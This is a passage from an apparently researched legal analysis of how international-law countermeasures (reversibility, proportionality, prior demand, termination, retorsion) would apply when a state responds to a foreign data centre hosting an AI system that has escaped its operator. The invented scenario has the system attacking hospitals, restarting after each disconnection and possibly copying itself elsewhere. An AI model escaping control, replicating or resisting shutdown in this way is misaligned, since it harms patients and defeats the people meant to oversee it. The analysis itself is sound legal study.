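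The most sensible reading probably lies between the two. The state should be able to restore whatever its measure acts on directly, but it need not make up for the ordinary losses people suffer while the measure lasts. In the data centre example, the state would have to be able to restore the machines and files, but not a fortnight's lost sales. The Articles do not draw this line explicitly, but it is consistent with both the Commission's warning about irreparable damage and Crawford's objection.

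The ICJ's judgment in the Danube case does not settle whether a countermeasure's effects must be reversible. The Court said that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance "and that the measure must therefore be reversible", but it did not apply this condition because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. It did not decide whether Czechoslovakia needed to show only that it could send the water back down the old channel, or also that the wetlands along the channel would recover.

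The Court also left open how strict the condition is. It stated the condition without exception, but the Commission added "as far as possible" to the Articles four years later. A host whose weights had been permanently lost could therefore cite the Court against the state that deleted them, which could cite the Commission in reply. The deleting state's argument is probably stronger, since the Court mentioned the condition only in passing and the Commission considered how it would work in practice. Some obligations cannot be performed late. The Commission's example is a duty to give notice of an activity, which is useless once the activity has taken place.

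### Choosing between measures that would work

Under the Commission's commentary on "as far as possible", an injured state that can choose between several lawful and effective countermeasures "should" select one that lets it resume performing its obligations afterwards. Dias says "must", as do Chen and colleagues, and that fits better with the Article's "shall".

Dias adds that the state has to choose a reversible measure only if one is available, and that it does not have to choose the most reversible one. If cutting the data centre's connection and locking the weights would both stop the attack, the injured state may do either, even though a connection is slightly easier to restore. But it must not delete the only copy of the weights instead.

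At $30,000 each, replacing the invented data centre's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million. Suppose also that training the system again would occupy the same number of chips for 90 days, at $2 per chip per hour. A new training run would then cost:

20,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 = $86.4 million

| Measure | What it takes to undo | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the connection | Reconnecting the machines | Almost nothing |
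| Locking the weights and keeping the key | Handing over the key | Almost nothing |
| Deleting one copy when backups exist | Loading a backup | Almost nothing |
| Deleting every copy | Training the system again | $86.4 million and at least 90 days |
| Wrecking the chips | Buying and installing new ones | $600 million, plus installation |

The first three measures are reversible on any reading, but the second and third carry risks. Locking the weights is reversible only while the injured state keeps the key safe, because losing the key would in effect delete the file. The measure would also look much like the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica, and the injured state would have to show that the host broke the law first and that it would hand over the key once the host complied.

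Deleting one copy of the weights is reversible only if a working backup exists. An injured state that merely assumes a large company keeps backups risks permanently destroying the company's weights without having decided that it needed to. It could avoid this risk by locking the file instead.

If every copy is gone, retraining the system does not fully remedy the loss. The company needs the original data and code, and even with both it will normally get a similar model rather than an identical one, because training is partly random. This doesn't matter on the reading that considers only the injured state's own obligation, since that state can go back to respecting the host's sovereignty at once. On the effects reading, the deletion is irreversible, or at best the company can partly repair it in several months.

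Destroying the chips costs about seven times as much as deleting the weights, but it is easier to reverse in one respect, because the company can buy more chips of the same kind, though a host subject to export controls might not be able to. In practice, the reversibility condition matters much more for model weights than for hardware. It will seldom decide a case about hardware, because burning out thousands of chips is probably a use of force and so cannot be a countermeasure.

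### If the system can be restarted

Suppose the injured state takes the machines offline on day 5. On day 6 the operator reconnects them to serve its other customers, the escaped system restarts, and the hospitals lose their records again. The injured state disconnects the machines twice more with the same result, and the host government still does nothing.

The injured state could now argue that it has run out of reversible measures that work. The Commission's rule governs a choice between effective measures, so the state does not have to prefer disconnecting the machines if that is ineffective, and "as far as possible" seems to allow it to delete the weights. The argument is serious because a host could otherwise defeat every lawful measure by letting the operator undo it.

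Given their purpose, countermeasures are effective if they stop the breach or get the host to stop it. They do not have to guarantee that the system will never run again. A lock that holds until the host government orders the operator to isolate the system is effective, even if someone could restart the system next year. An injured state that wants permanent certainty is asking for a guarantee that the harm will not recur, and the Commission doubted that a state could properly take countermeasures for that alone.

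The injured state also has to consider measures that do not target the machines. Freezing the host's assets might persuade it to cut the data centre's power, and the injured state could lift the freeze afterwards. But if the freeze would take months to work, it is a poor alternative while patients are in danger. Dias acknowledges that states do not always have measures with easily reversible effects.

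The injured state must also show that deletion would work better than disconnecting the machines. If the operator has a backup, it can reload the weights as easily as it can reconnect the machines. If the system has already copied itself elsewhere, deleting the weights in one data centre will not end the attack. The claim that only deletion can stop the system is therefore convincing only if the injured state has good reason to think it can reach every copy that matters, which is hard to know when the system has escaped its operator. Some copies may also be in countries that have done nothing wrong, and the host state's breach does not excuse an operation there.

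### Punishment and disarmament

Even if deletion would work, critics can object that permanent destruction is punishment. During the drafting, Crawford argued that irrevocable damage would amount to punishment, and he found it hard to see how confiscating a state's property or destroying its embassy could help bring it back into compliance. The final commentary says only that irreparable damage "could" be punishment, so a state could still try to show that it destroyed something for a different reason.

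The objection is strongest if countermeasures may be used only to press the host to act. If the injured state locks a company's weights, the host can restore access by complying. Deleting the weights gives up that leverage. Dias observes that irreversible measures can be more coercive and therefore more effective. That may be true of a threat to delete the weights, or of a deletion that makes the host worry about its other systems, but it is much less convincing when the deleted weights were the only thing at stake.

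If a state may also use countermeasures to stop the harm directly, as Dias argues, the loss of leverage matters less. An injured state that deletes the weights during an attack can argue that it was ending the attack. But if the host has already isolated the system, deletion doesn't stop anything, and it looks more like punishment for the attack or disarmament to prevent another.

Disarmament is a separate problem because the host was obliged only to stop the attack. It had to destroy the weights only if it had no other reasonable way to stop the system, so an injured state that destroys them as a precaution goes beyond what the host was obliged to do.

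A treaty could change this. Suppose the host had agreed to destroy any model that escaped its operator's control, and then refused to do so. The host would owe the deletion of every copy, and restoring the weights would put it back in breach, so it would make little sense to object that the deletion was irreversible. The injured state would still need the broad reading of "induce", because it would be performing the host's obligation itself, and the treaty might require it to use another procedure first.

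### Frozen and confiscated money

Lawyers have not yet had to decide whether a state may delete a foreign AI system, but they have argued at length about the similar question of whether governments may confiscate frozen Russian state assets. Unlike a freeze, confiscation may not be easy to reverse, and Dias thinks it raises much the same problem as a cyber operation that permanently destroys property.

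Opponents say that confiscation cannot be a lawful countermeasure because it has a "more definite impact" or irreversible consequences. Dias cites the international lawyers Ingrid Wuerth, Menno Kamminga and Antonios Tzanakopoulos, among others, for this argument. The argument fits well with the Commission's working rule, under which a state has to prefer a freeze if one is available and effective.

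Dias argues that the Articles require reversibility only as far as possible, and that confiscation need not be permanent. At least in theory, a government could revoke the seizure once Russia complied, then return the property or repay the cash. Whether it could do so in practice depends partly on its domestic law, a point on which she cites Philippa Webb's 2024 study for the European Parliament. But she thinks each case must depend on whether confiscation promotes compliance and is proportionate.

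The two sides disagree partly about whether the freeze works. It had not ended the war when Dias wrote in 2024, so a supporter of confiscation could call it ineffective. An opponent could reply that Western governments can still offer to return the money if Russia complies, and that they would lose this option by spending it. The injured state and the host could have the same argument over the weights. In both disputes, "as far as possible" is of limited use until someone decides how long a reversible measure must go without success before it counts as a failure.

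The comparison with confiscated money gives only limited support for deleting weights. A government that spends $40 million of confiscated money can later repay the same amount, but it cannot replace a unique model after deleting the only copy. Confiscated money can also go towards the reparation that the responsible state owes, whereas deleting the weights does not repair any hospital computers. Someone who accepts confiscation for the reasons Dias gives could therefore still reject destroying the only copy of a model.

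The case for deletion is stronger in another respect. Money in a frozen account does no harm, so a state can wait, but a locked AI system may start attacking hospitals again if the operator gets around the lock. The analogy with frozen money holds only if the injured state can keep the system inactive, which is in doubt if the operator has already restarted it three times.

### Could the injured state keep a copy?

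The injured state could make deletion reversible by copying the weights first. It would then delete them from the data centre, keep the copy unused, and return it once the host had met its obligations. This would be closer to a seizure the state intends to reverse than to destruction.

An injured state that copies the model weights before deleting them would hold an expensive trade secret belonging to a foreign company, and the host would have good reason to suspect theft. Taking the copy might also breach obligations that deletion alone would not, and the injured state would have to excuse those breaches too. If the system is as dangerous as the injured state claims, giving a second government a copy may not make anyone safer. Having a neutral state or an international body hold a sealed copy would reduce these problems, but this is unlikely to be arranged during an attack. Locking the file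 where it is usually achieves the same result and raises less suspicion.

The injured state has to end the measure once the host complies, so it may have to return the weights or the key and make a system that attacked its hospitals usable again. This may be uncomfortable, but it follows from the purpose of a countermeasure. The injured state can still insist that the host first keep the system isolated, because otherwise the breach has not really ended.

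In the invented example, it would therefore be sensible for the injured state to start by disconnecting the machines or locking the weights, and to repeat this if necessary. Deleting every copy becomes defensible only if the attack is continuing, reversible measures have failed or plainly would fail, and deletion would stop the attack. Even then, the injured state would be relying on the broad reading of "induce" and on a cautious "could" in the Commission's commentary. If it also deleted the company's research files and unrelated models, a tribunal could easily call the operation punishment.

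Once the host has contained the system, a government that fears another escape needs a legal basis other than countermeasures for destroying the weights. The host might consent, perhaps as part of a settlement. Otherwise the government could plead necessity, but a contained system may no longer pose an imminent peril.

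## How much damage may the response do, and to whom?

A measure that the injured state can fully reverse is still unlawful if it does too much harm while it lasts. Under Article 51 of the ILC Articles, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and "the rights in question". In its commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the Commission explains that proportionality depends on the amount of loss, the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects.

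A state does not have to respond to a breach by suspending the obligation that was breached, but Dias notes that its response is more likely to be proportionate if it suspends that obligation or a closely related one.

The Commission's requirement that countermeasures be commensurate is stricter than earlier tests. The Naulilaa arbitrators had condemned reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act, and the Commission's 1996 draft prohibited countermeasures that were "out of proportion". The Commission later decided that such a negative test might allow too much latitude. A borderline response that nobody can call clearly excessive could pass the old test but fail the new one if the acting state cannot show that it is commensurate.

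### Pan Am's flight to Paris

In 1946 France and the United States made an agreement on civil air services, and in 1960 they added a route from the American west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 the airline Pan Am announced that it would resume flights on this route and move passengers to a smaller plane in London, which the industry calls a change of gauge. France objected that the agreement did not allow this, according to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a summary from an institute at New York University.

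Pan Am began flying at the start of May. Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946* recounts that on the airline's second attempt, French police ordered the pilot back to London without letting any passengers off. On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, with Pan Am continuing to fly in the meantime. It also required French airlines to get advance approval for their routes to the United States, and then ordered Air France to suspend its flights to Los Angeles. On 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate, according to the text of the award held by the National Security Archive.

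France refused to let an American airline change planes in London. The United States responded by suspending a French airline's Los Angeles service entirely, which the Commission accepts was rather more severe in its economic effect, but the arbitrators upheld the suspension. They thought comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because France's refusal also raised a question of principle. The United States had built its air transport policy on many agreements with other countries, and in that light they found that its measures did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate".

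This was a generous ruling. The arbitrators admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence and that they could make only "a very approximative appreciation". The French arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted the tribunal's legal analysis but had "serious doubts" about the result. Almost any government can describe a breach as a threat to a principle. The arbitrators also asked only whether the response was *clearly* disproportionate, and the Commission left the word "clearly" out of Article 51.

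### The diversion of the Danube

Hungary's breach in the Danube case was much larger, since it abandoned the joint project after Czechoslovakia had built much of its own share. But Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river into a canal that fed its power station at Gabčíkovo. The ICJ found that the canal took between 80 and 90% of the river's water before returning it to the main riverbed.

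The Court began with the rights at stake and did not compare the two countries' financial losses. It relied on a 1929 ruling about the River Oder, in which its predecessor had held that the states along a navigable river share a common right to it as equals. The Court said that modern law had strengthened this principle for other uses of rivers. It found that Czechoslovakia, by unilaterally taking control of a shared resource, had deprived Hungary of its "equitable and reasonable share" of the Danube, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, the wetlands on the Hungarian side. It therefore judged the diversion disproportionate. Hungary's earlier agreement to a joint diversion did not entitle Czechoslovakia to carry out one by itself.

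The importance of a principle helped a state that took countermeasures in 1978 but led another to lose in 1997. A state that disables a foreign data centre could face either result. It would stress the safety of its patients, and the host would stress its authority over its own infrastructure. The host's argument is weaker than Hungary's in one respect, because the host does not share the data centre with the injured state as Hungary shared the river.

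### Proportionate to what?

Governments have disagreed about what the response should be measured against. The Commission compares it mainly with the injury. During the drafting, the United States, Japan and Ireland argued that the test should also consider what it takes to make the responsible state comply, so a response could exceed the injury if a smaller one would not work. Dias finds the same approach in Denmark's position on cyber operations and in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, though she points out that the sources the Manual cites do not support it. Austria suggested in 1992 that the "true criterion" was necessity rather than proportionality.

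The case for this second yardstick is that a limit based on injury favours a host that can afford the losses. Suppose the host would switch off the escaped AI system only if it faced losses of $2 billion. If the injured state is allowed to cause losses of only about $40 million, the host can accept them and leave the system running.

The objection is that this approach would let the injured state do more damage as the host became more stubborn. In this example, it could cause 50 times the loss it had suffered, and it would be the first to judge whether that was enough. Two stubborn governments could keep escalating for a long time. Dias warns that the approach could legitimise excessive or punitive measures, and the Commission insists that proportionality limits even measures needed to secure compliance.

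The Commission's yardstick has better support. The ICJ used it in the Danube case, and in 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body called the rule in Article 51 a recognised principle of customary law. It noted that the United States had also accepted proportionality, but the American statement it quoted did not specify a yardstick. The limit is also less rigid than the objection about rich hosts implies, because the injury grows if the host lets the attack continue, and the injured state may then respond more strongly.

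### Can the feared harm count?

An AI system that has done modest damage so far may be capable of far worse. Suppose the injured state believes there is a 1% chance that the escaped system will go on to disable its power grid, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

If the injured state could add this expected loss to the $40 million its hospitals have lost, it could justify a response more than 13 times as large. But the expected loss falls to $50 million if the probability is 0.1%, and rises to $2.5 billion if it is 5%. The size of the lawful response would depend mainly on a probability estimate that nobody can check.

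A government that wants its response to reflect the harm an AI system might do later would have to treat that risk as part of the "gravity" of the host's breach. There are good reasons to reject this approach. The injury "suffered" most naturally means harm that has already happened, and gravity describes what the host did, not what the AI system might do next. Counting feared harm would also weaken the rule that a state may not take countermeasures before a breach, because a government could wait for a rival to commit a minor breach and then respond on the scale of its fears.

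On the other hand, the seriousness of a failure to prevent harm surely depends on the harm the duty is meant to prevent. A government that ignores a leaking chemical plant commits a graver breach than one that ignores a blocked drain, even if each has so far ruined only one field. The Air Services award offers some support for this view, because the arbitrators looked beyond the losses on one route to the wider interests France's refusal affected.

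The most defensible position is probably that risk can make a breach graver but cannot replace injury. The Commission writes that Article 51 relates proportionality "primarily" to the injury suffered, so the gravity of the breach can adjust the limit set by the injury but not replace it. A risk should count only if the host knew about it and had a duty to reduce it. On this view, the danger to the power grid might justify a shutdown that costs the host somewhat more than $40 million, but hardly one that costs $540 million. Gravity can also lower the limit, since a host that was slow to act has committed a less serious breach than one that understood the danger and refused to act.

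Where no harm has happened yet, there may be very little to measure a response against. If the host's only breach was failing to make a report a treaty required, its neighbours might reasonably withhold information they owed it under the same treaty, but they could hardly justify disabling a data centre.

### Private owners and third states

The injured state is excused only for breaching obligations that it owes to the responsible state. If the same act breaches an obligation to a third state, the injured state remains responsible for that breach.

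Other countries and companies may still suffer losses from a countermeasure. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that suspends the responsible state's transit rights, which disrupts other countries' traffic. In its July 2001 draft, the Commission explained that those countries cannot complain unless the injured state had promised them that the transit rights would remain unaffected. A countermeasure that suspends a trade agreement is also not unlawful merely because a company loses business or goes bankrupt as a result.

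A measure can be lawful even though it disables privately owned machines. Dias stresses that a state may direct countermeasures at a private body only if the body's conduct is attributable to the responsible state. Her example of a lawful side effect involves a private server that the responsible state is itself using for an attack. In the invented example the host is not using the data centre, so the measure needs a more careful justification. The injured state suspends its duty to respect the host's sovereignty, which it owes only to the host, because the host has failed to stop the system. If it disabled the machines to punish the developer, it would be directing the countermeasure at the wrong party.

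Sometimes a company does have rights of its own. *Countermeasures* reports that the arbitrators in the Corn Products case distinguished the rights of third parties from their mere interests. They held that the North American Free Trade Agreement gave investors their own substantive rights, so a measure aimed at the United States could not excuse Mexico's treatment of an American company. The arbitrators in the Archer Daniels Midland case had taken the opposite view of investors' rights a year earlier, so the point is unsettled. The question matters less for a remote shutdown, because investment treaties usually require a state to protect only property in its own territory. The developer would have a better claim if the injured state seized offices or servers that the developer had in that state.

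### The other 300 customers

Suppose that 40 of the data centre's 300 other customers are abroad, including a neighbouring government's tax office, and that one customer in the host state is a hospital. The injured state takes the whole data centre offline. If customers lose an average of $20,000 a day each, and the operator loses $2 an hour in rent on each of its 20,000 chips, the daily cost is:

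300 × $20,000 + 20,000 × 24 × $2 = $6.96 million

The losses from the shutdown would pass $40 million during the sixth day. They might exceed the relevant injury sooner, because hospital damage from before the host knew of the attack does not count. If the host's failure to act caused only $15 million of the damage, the losses would pass that figure during the third day.

A tribunal would probably not treat either day as a deadline. Patients' safety matters more than lost sales, so a shutdown of a week or two could still be proportionate while the attack continued. The same measure would be very hard to defend after several months. The injured state also has to consider its measures together, since the Commission rejects the idea that a responsible state is open to "any form or combination of countermeasures". If the injured state also freezes the host's assets, the shutdown has to be correspondingly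 lighter.

A narrower operation would be safer. If the AI system runs on 1,000 of the chips and the injured state can isolate them, most of the other customers may barely notice. Article 51 does not expressly require a state to choose the least harmful measure, but the Archer Daniels Midland arbitrators found Mexico's tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued the same aim without impairing investors' protection. An injured state that shut down everything because it was easier might lose for a similar reason. Dias adds that cyber operations call for extra precaution because their effects can spread beyond their targets.

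The hospital raises a separate problem, because under Article 50(1)(b) countermeasures may not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. Lawyers dispute which rights are fundamental but generally agree that the right to life is. The Commission cites a UN committee's 1997 warning against "the collateral infliction of suffering upon the most vulnerable groups" in a country under sanctions.

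Dias thinks the label matters less than whether the injured state would breach a human rights obligation that binds it. This depends partly on whether the injured state owes such obligations to patients in another country whom it can reach only through a network. The UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights disagree about how far the right to life applies abroad. A cautious government would follow the Committee's broader view and keep the hospital's service running, or choose another measure if it could not. The host state's neglect of foreign patients does not reduce the protection that its own patients have.

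Most of the foreign customers have lost only business, which gives their governments no claim. But if the neighbouring state's tax office can no longer collect taxes, that state could argue that the injured state has violated its sovereignty by interfering with an inherently governmental function. The host's breach is no defence to that claim. The injured state might reply that it could not have foreseen the effect, and Dias accepts that there may be no breach if an effect is unforeseeable or too remote. But a government that had already searched the data centre's systems for the AI would struggle to claim that it did not know who else was using them.

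## What warning is owed, and when must the measures end?

Article 52(1) of the ILC Articles requires the injured state to take two steps before it acts against the data centre. It must call on the host to stop the breach and repair the damage (the "prior demand"). It must also notify the host that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Article 52(2) lets a state skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand, when it needs "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights.

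These steps can be quick. According to Chen and colleagues, the injured state may send the demand and the notice at the same time, and it need not reveal which measures it plans. It must offer talks but need not wait for them to fail. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000) describes an earlier, stricter draft that allowed "full-scale countermeasures" only if negotiations had not settled the dispute within a reasonable time. The final Articles have no such waiting period, and the Air Services arbitrators accepted that a state may take countermeasures while talks continue.

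### Does an urgent case need a demand?

The ICJ listed a prior demand for compliance among the conditions for countermeasures in its Danube judgment. James Crawford derived this condition from the purpose of countermeasures, which is to bring a state back into compliance. A state may not realise that it is breaking the law, and if it complies once told, countermeasures are unnecessary. In 1992 his predecessor at the International Law Commission, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, surveyed past disputes and found that the demand came first in the great majority of incidents, including urgent ones. States had sometimes frozen assets urgently without a demand, but he attributed this partly to the two sides having already exchanged accusations.

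Governments have since disagreed about whether the demand is always required in cases involving cyber operations. Dias, whose survey runs to early 2024, finds at least five that would skip it in exceptional urgent cases: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. The Czech Republic applies the requirement strictly. France, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland say only that urgency may excuse a state from giving notice of its countermeasures, and leave open whether it may also skip the demand.

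Those seven governments may not have meant to distinguish between the two steps, since "notification" can loosely cover both. In 2021 Britain said explicitly that the prior notice it would waive includes the demand to comply. But five statements are weak evidence that a customary rule has changed, and Dias concludes that the demand is still required. The Chinese and European members of Chen and colleagues' group both still require it, even in urgent cases.

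The governments that want an exception cite the need for speed and secrecy. A cyber operation can do most of its damage within hours, and a demand may prompt the host to move the system or shut the injured state out. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that international law could not require a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities to defend itself.

Urgency is a poor reason for skipping the demand, because making one takes minutes. Dias points out that the law prescribes no form or timetable. A general public condemnation may be enough if it covers the breach in question. A state facing repeated attacks can rely on what it said about an earlier one, or on a collective protest such as the General Assembly's 2022 resolution condemning Russia's aggression against Ukraine. In an urgent case, the state could act immediately after making the demand.

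The need for secrecy is a better argument, but mainly against giving notice of countermeasures. A demand to stop attacks on hospitals does not reveal whether the injured state can reach the data centre. If the host is running the attack itself, however, the demand gives it warning of a response, and even a short warning could matter.

The duty to give notice in advance also has weaker support in customary law. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Ireland, Japan and other governments objected to a strict version during the drafting. Dias would let a state give notice afterwards, even in non-urgent cases, if advance notice would defeat the measure and the two sides could still settle their dispute peacefully.

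Both groups in Chen and colleagues' paper require the injured state to tell the host about an urgent measure. The Chinese members want this notice given during the measure or promptly afterwards, because a host that does not notice the pressure has no reason to change its conduct. They would also require the injured state to try to settle the dispute first in every case, because they say negotiation is always available. That goes beyond the Articles, which require only an offer to negotiate, and it could reward a host for prolonging the talks while the damage grows.

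### What three days of waiting costs

In the invented example, the injured state sends its demand on day 2, and the host has still done nothing by day 5. Suppose the system has infected 500 hospital computers when the demand goes out, and the number doubles every 12 hours. By day 5, it has doubled six times, to 32,000.

| Wait after the demand | Doublings | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
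| 12 hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 days | 6 | 32,000 |

The rate is invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable machines. A slower attack would also weaken the case for haste. If the number doubled every three days, it would double only once during the same wait. An injured state that pleads urgency therefore needs some evidence of how fast the harm is growing.

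The injured state could give the host 12 hours to respond instead of three days. It could also send the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate in one message, or send the notice and the offer only after it had acted.

The injured state has less freedom to shorten its own investigation, because it acts at its own risk if it is wrong about the breach. It must also allow the host the reasonable time that due diligence gives it to check a report and act on it, because the host has not broken the law until that time has passed. In the main example, the host had already known about the attack for a day when the demand arrived, so its time had arguably run out. The injured state then had a good case for acting on day 2, soon after making its demand.

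### When the host learns of the system from the demand

If the host did not know about the system, the first message to it is only a warning. Article 52 requires a call on the *responsible* state, and a government that has just heard of the attack is not yet responsible for failing to stop it. The host is in breach only if it fails to take reasonable steps after the warning.

This limits the argument that a state can make its demand and act at once. The argument holds against a government that is running the attack or has been ignoring it, but a government that learns of the attack from the demand must have time to respond. The injured state could try to combine the two steps by asking the host to isolate the system by a stated hour and adding that it will treat failure as a breach the host must end and repair. A short second message when the hour passes would remove any doubt about whether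 a conditional demand is enough.

Article 43 of the ILC Articles allows but does not require the injured state to specify in its demand what the host should do and what reparation it wants. The demand does not need formal diplomatic wording either. In 1992, when the ICJ considered whether Nauru had waited too long to bring a claim against Australia, it took account of press reports of what Nauru's leader had said years earlier.

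A host that has to find the system needs more than this legal minimum. A useful demand would identify the data centre, give the times of the attacks and include enough technical evidence for the host's engineers to trace them. It would describe the harmful traffic but leave open whether an AI system is producing it, because a host that looks only for an AI system may miss a human attacker.

How a warning is delivered also matters. When OpenAI wrote to Australia about the Medicare intrusion, its email sat in a public inbox for nearly 36 hours. At the invented rate, the number of infected computers in the injured state would double three times during that delay, an eightfold increase before anyone in the host government read the message.

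### The US-China incident channel

A direct line between governments could avoid such delays. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September announcements by the White House and China's State Council that the two countries will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology super intelligence, while the State Council calls it AI.

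The US and Chinese governments have discussed an emergency channel for several years. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The agenda had changed by 2026. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Both risks resemble the facts of the invented example.

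The channel was apparently not yet working in mid-November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent had said the two countries were establishing it. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it a proposed channel. According to Arab48, the White House's September document did not specify how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or which incidents would qualify.

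In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects they would need dedicated technical staff. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to concentrate on incidents that cause major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system taking a hospital offline in an unintended cyberattack.

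Once the channel works, either government could probably use it to make a prior demand, since the law does not require a particular form. But an incident report is not automatically a demand, because technical staff could pass on a data centre's address without alleging a breach or asking the other government to end one. A message meant as a demand would have to make that clear and reach officials who can answer for their government.

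Sending demands through the channel could also make it less useful. The channel will be most useful if each government reports failures of its own country's systems, and a government that expects legal claims in return may report less. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An injured state could send the warning through the channel and the demand through its embassy. If the host already knew of the attack, the injured state could send both at the same time.

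The channel would be especially useful for the early alarm, because a warning does not require a breach and the host could still prevent the harm. Only the United States and China have agreed to it, so it would not help most pairs of countries. Other governments can find each other's officials in a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024.

### When the measures must stop

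Under Article 52(3), the injured state must suspend its countermeasures "without undue delay" if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both parties. The official text, annexed to General Assembly resolution 56/83 in 2001, requires both conditions. The host therefore cannot get its data centre back merely by starting a court case while the system is still attacking hospitals. If the host stops the attack but no court has the case, the injured state may keep its countermeasures in place to obtain compensation, provided they are still proportionate.

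The Commission requires suspension because a court may be able to order provisional measures, which protect the injured state while the case continues. Dias notes that proceedings in a political body such as the Security Council do not trigger the duty to suspend, nor does an arbitration between the host and a private victim. The Commission adds in its commentary that a tribunal the parties have agreed to create but not yet set up does not trigger it either. In an AI emergency, the duty may therefore not arise for weeks or months, if at all.

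Article 52(4) removes the duty to suspend countermeasures if the host does not take part in the proceedings in good faith. Suppose the host isolates the system on day 6, the ICJ receives the case, and the injured state reconnects the data centre. The Court then orders the host to preserve the operator's records, but the host lets the operator erase them. The injured state could then resume its countermeasures because, under the commentary, ignoring such an order counts as a failure to cooperate.

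Article 53 requires the injured state to end countermeasures permanently once the host has met its obligations to stop the breach and repair the damage. Dias considers this rule uncontroversial and says those obligations include assurances that the breach will not happen again. On a strict reading, a host that has isolated the system and paid for the damage but refuses to give such an assurance has not fully complied. The injured state should probably end its measures anyway, given the Commission's doubts about using countermeasures to obtain assurances.

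An urgent countermeasure may have to end sooner. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group would end it once the urgency has passed. If the data centre is offline and the hospitals are recovering, the injured state has time to give notice and offer to negotiate, and it would need to do both to justify keeping the data centre offline.

### If copies may survive

Suppose the host has isolated the system, but nobody knows whether another copy of the model weights exists. The injured state may want to keep the data centre offline until it is certain that there is no other copy. The law does not allow this, because nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, so the countermeasure might never end.

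Whether the measures may continue depends on whether the host is still in breach. If a second copy on its territory is attacking the hospitals, and the host knows this and could stop it, the breach continues. If the host isolated the original but refuses to ask the operator about backups, the injured state can argue that the host has not yet taken all reasonable steps. This argument is much weaker if any surviving copy is idle. If a copy is running in another country, the original host is not responsible for stopping it there, and that country's government is entitled to a warning and time to act.

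The words "without undue delay" probably allow the injured state a short check before it suspends its measures. It could restore service in stages, starting with the 300 other customers and keeping offline the machines that ran the system while engineers from both countries look for signs of copying. If it continued the shutdown after the host had complied, it would be responsible for the extra losses.

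A surviving copy of the AI system might start attacking the hospitals a month later. Dias accepts that an earlier protest can serve as the demand when a breach continues or recurs, but the host may not know about this copy. The injured state should therefore send a fresh warning and give the host a chance to act before disabling the machines again.

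## What can be done without touching the foreign machines?

The injured state in the invented example has no cyber force, so it could not switch off the data centre even with a perfect legal case. It can still protest, send diplomats home, stop aid, refuse to sell chips, freeze assets or ground aircraft. Any of these acts that breach an obligation to the host must meet the same conditions for countermeasures as a remote shutdown, while the rest need no legal justification.

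### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. The International Law Commission's commentary, reproduced in *Countermeasures*, lists embargoes and limits on diplomatic relations as examples. Retorsion is lawful whatever the state's motive, so a state may stop voluntary aid purely to punish the host, though it may never use a countermeasure for that purpose.

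To classify a measure, a government has to ask whether any treaty or customary rule requires it to provide what it plans to withhold:

- Protest is always open to it, since no rule protects a state from criticism.
- Expelling diplomats is lawful because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a state declare them unwelcome at any time, without giving reasons. Arresting them would be a breach, and one that a countermeasure could not excuse.
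- Visa bans are usually lawful, but some states have promised to admit certain people. The United States, for example, has agreed to let in foreign delegates to the UN in New York.
- Ending aid is lawful if the aid was voluntary. If a treaty commits the donor to this year's payment, stopping it is a breach.
- Blocking the data centre's traffic on the injured state's own networks is generally lawful. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, allows members to suspend international services if they notify the others immediately.
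- Closing the market to the host's AI services may be a breach. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, members choose which sectors to open, but must generally treat all other members alike even in the rest.

The United States stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and banned trade with it in 1985. In 1986, the ICJ held that none of these measures violated the customary rule against intervention. But the trade ban breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Without such a treaty, the same ban could have been retorsion.

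Because retorsion requires no earlier breach, it carries much less legal risk if the acting state has misread the facts. A government that is only 54% sure the host is at fault can expel the host's ambassador and owe nothing if it is wrong.

### Does trade law require a state to sell chips?

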